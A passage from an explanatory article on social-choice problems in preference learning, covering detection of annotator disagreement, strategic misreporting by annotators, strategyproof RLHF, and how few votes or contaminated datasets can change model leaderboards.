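| Helpfulness comparisons only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without labels for the criterion. But r² differs so much between versions that no fixed value separates agreement from disagreement. In the second version, r² is 0.53 for harmlessness alone, the same as for the combined data in the first. An auditor would need to compare the result with that for similar data known to follow one criterion.

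The method can also get wrong which options people disagree about. Its loss treats the values of a and b as independent draws, although the same annotator judges both. On the win rates in the main example, the fit keeps improving as A's standard deviation grows relative to the other two. The model would correctly show strong disagreement but attribute almost all of it to A, even though people's utilities for C vary nearly as much (the standard deviations are 0.23 for C and 0.24 for A).

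Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distributions to make a reward model more cautious, by scoring each response at the bottom 1% of its range instead of at its mean. On the prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, the ordinary model fitted to both subsets scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The version with evenly spaced values did so 32.1% of the time when scored at the mean, but 13.4% with the cautious scoring. Its accuracy on helpfulness was the same either way. These results come from one dataset and models from 2023.

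Later work has focused on modelling disagreement instead of only detecting it. An and Du describe PAL, a 2024 method that learns a shared representation of preferences and separate rewards for people or groups, and can adapt to a new user from a few examples. Halpern and colleagues describe similar methods that estimate a user's position in a shared space from a few choices. Methods that fit a reward to each person need annotator identifiers, so the 2023 test is still useful to an outsider who has only anonymous comparisons.

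### Incentives to misreport

An audit of records assumes that the recorded answers are honest. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, limits how far any voting rule can ensure honesty. If a rule always picks a single winner and at least three options can win, then either one voter decides every outcome or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

The theorem doesn't establish how often people can gain by misreporting or how many must do it, and this varies between the rules. B wins the main example under Borda's rule with an evenly mixed pool, although everyone in group 1 prefers A. Members of group 1 can help A by falsely choosing C whenever they compare B with C. If more than 15% of the population (about 27% of group 1) does this, B's summed win rate falls below A's 1.10 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators who understand the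 standard fit have a reason to misreport.

Members of group 1 can exaggerate, as described earlier, by rating A at 1 and the other options at 0. Under average utility, this puts A ahead of C once more than 17.5% of the population (about 32% of group 1) does it.

Majority rule and the maximal lottery both choose A in the main example, and nobody can gain by lying. Groups 2 and 3 would prefer another winner, but they already vote against A in both its contests.

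When majority preferences form a cycle, people can again gain by misreporting their preferences. In the cycle example, 35% of people rank the responses B, C, A. Kemeny and minimax choose A, which this group ranks last, and the maximal lottery chooses it with probability one half. If everyone in the group claims to prefer C to B, C beats both other responses by 60% to 40%. C then wins under all three rules, so the group is certain to get its second choice.

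These manipulations require people to know roughly how everyone else will answer, and many of them to act together. Ordinary paid annotators seldom know the other answers or the rule for combining them. An organised group that recruits its own members as annotators could know both. Annotator identifiers would help an auditor find a block of people who all give C the same unlikely support.

### Training that resists strategic answers

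In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who each want the final policy to suit their own preferences. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. They prove that two existing methods are not strategyproof, including MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group. They show that under the other method, one strategic labeller can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, this labeller disagrees with everyone else and claims to care intensely about a feature that affects nobody's utility.

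With k labellers, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Random dictatorship, which chooses a random labeller's favourite response, shows how such a loss can arise. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and an eleventh response is worth 0.99 to everyone. Random dictatorship gives an average utility of 0.10, while the eleventh response would give 0.99.

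Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It assumes that each labeller's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and has three steps:

1. The developer estimates each labeller's weights separately, with a range of uncertainty.
2. For each feature, the developer takes the median weight across labellers.
3. The developer chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within the uncertainty.

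The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five labellers assign a feature the weights −3, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.6. If the first labeller reports −300 instead, the median stays at 1 and the mean falls to −58.8.

For this to work, the developer must be able to adjust each feature of the policy's responses independently. Otherwise a labeller could lie about one feature to gain on another. Each labeller must also provide a lot of data, because the guarantee on average utility improves with more labellers only if the number of comparisons from each one grows faster than the square of the number of labellers. A median can also differ greatly from an average when the population is split into groups of unequal size, as in the earlier case where the majority won every dispute. The method therefore offers some protection against exaggeration, but it loses information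 about strong minority preferences and needs annotator identifiers, which many datasets leave out.

Other researchers have proposed payments that reward truthful answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical.

### How few changes move a leaderboard

Leaderboards that rank language models offer the best evidence on how small a change can reverse a real result, because outsiders can obtain the data. Huang, Shen and colleagues tested rankings fitted with the Bradley–Terry model by looking for the few votes whose removal would change the leader. Because trying every combination of votes would take too long, their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, drops the most influential ones, and refits the scores exactly. It starts with the closest rivals and can drop votes between any two models. Checking about 50,000 votes takes less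 than three minutes on a personal computer.

Researchers changed the top model on Chatbot Arena by dropping 0.003% of the votes, which would be one or two votes in a set of 50,000. Each reversal they report is certain, because they recomputed the ranking without the dropped votes. Their method can miss other reversals, though, so a leaderboard that passes the test may still be fragile. The method also identifies the decisive votes, so an auditor can read the responses and judge whether those votes were reasonable. Rankings from MT-bench were more robust, which the researchers attribute to its expert annotators and carefully written prompts. Rankings based on human judgements were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on language-model judgements.

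Rankings can be this fragile without any cheating. A small disturbance can swap two models with nearly equal scores, so the sensible conclusion is that the data don't show which is better. The same fragility means that an attacker needs few votes to change the ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred injected votes changed the top rankings on Chatbot Arena.

The same check would take far more computation for a reward model. Refitting one score per language model is quick, but refitting a reward model means training a neural network again.

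In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of manipulation, in which a developer trains a model on the benchmark's test data. They treat each dataset as a voter and each language model as a candidate. For each model, they calculate the fewest datasets its developer would have to train on to put it first. The table shows the median over all models for two benchmarks. A model's mean win rate is the share of models it matches or beats on a dataset, averaged over datasets. Without ties, mean win rate gives the same ranking as Borda's rule.

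| Aggregation rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean score is easy to rig on MMLU because a developer can pick the subjects on which the model has the most room to improve. Under pairwise majority, rigging half of the datasets, rounded up, is always enough to stop any single rival from winning. Mean win rate is the hardest to rig because the model has to overtake its rivals on nearly every dataset.

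These medians describe a typical model, which starts well below the top; models closer to the top need to train on far fewer subjects. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place under the mean score by training on at most five subjects, compared with 5% under mean win rate or pairwise majority. With only 22 models, the difference is three models versus one. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a dataset raises the model's score on it to 100% without lowering its other scores, which makes rigging look easier than it is.

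Their result doesn't show that Borda's rule resists dishonest annotators. A developer who trains on test data can only move its own model up, which leaves the order of its rivals unchanged. Annotators can also push a rival down, as group 1 did to B by ranking it below C. A model's mean win rate, like its Borda score, also depends on which other models it is compared with. Partly for this reason, HELM, a public evaluation suite that had adopted mean win rate, used the mean score for a new leaderboard in 2025.
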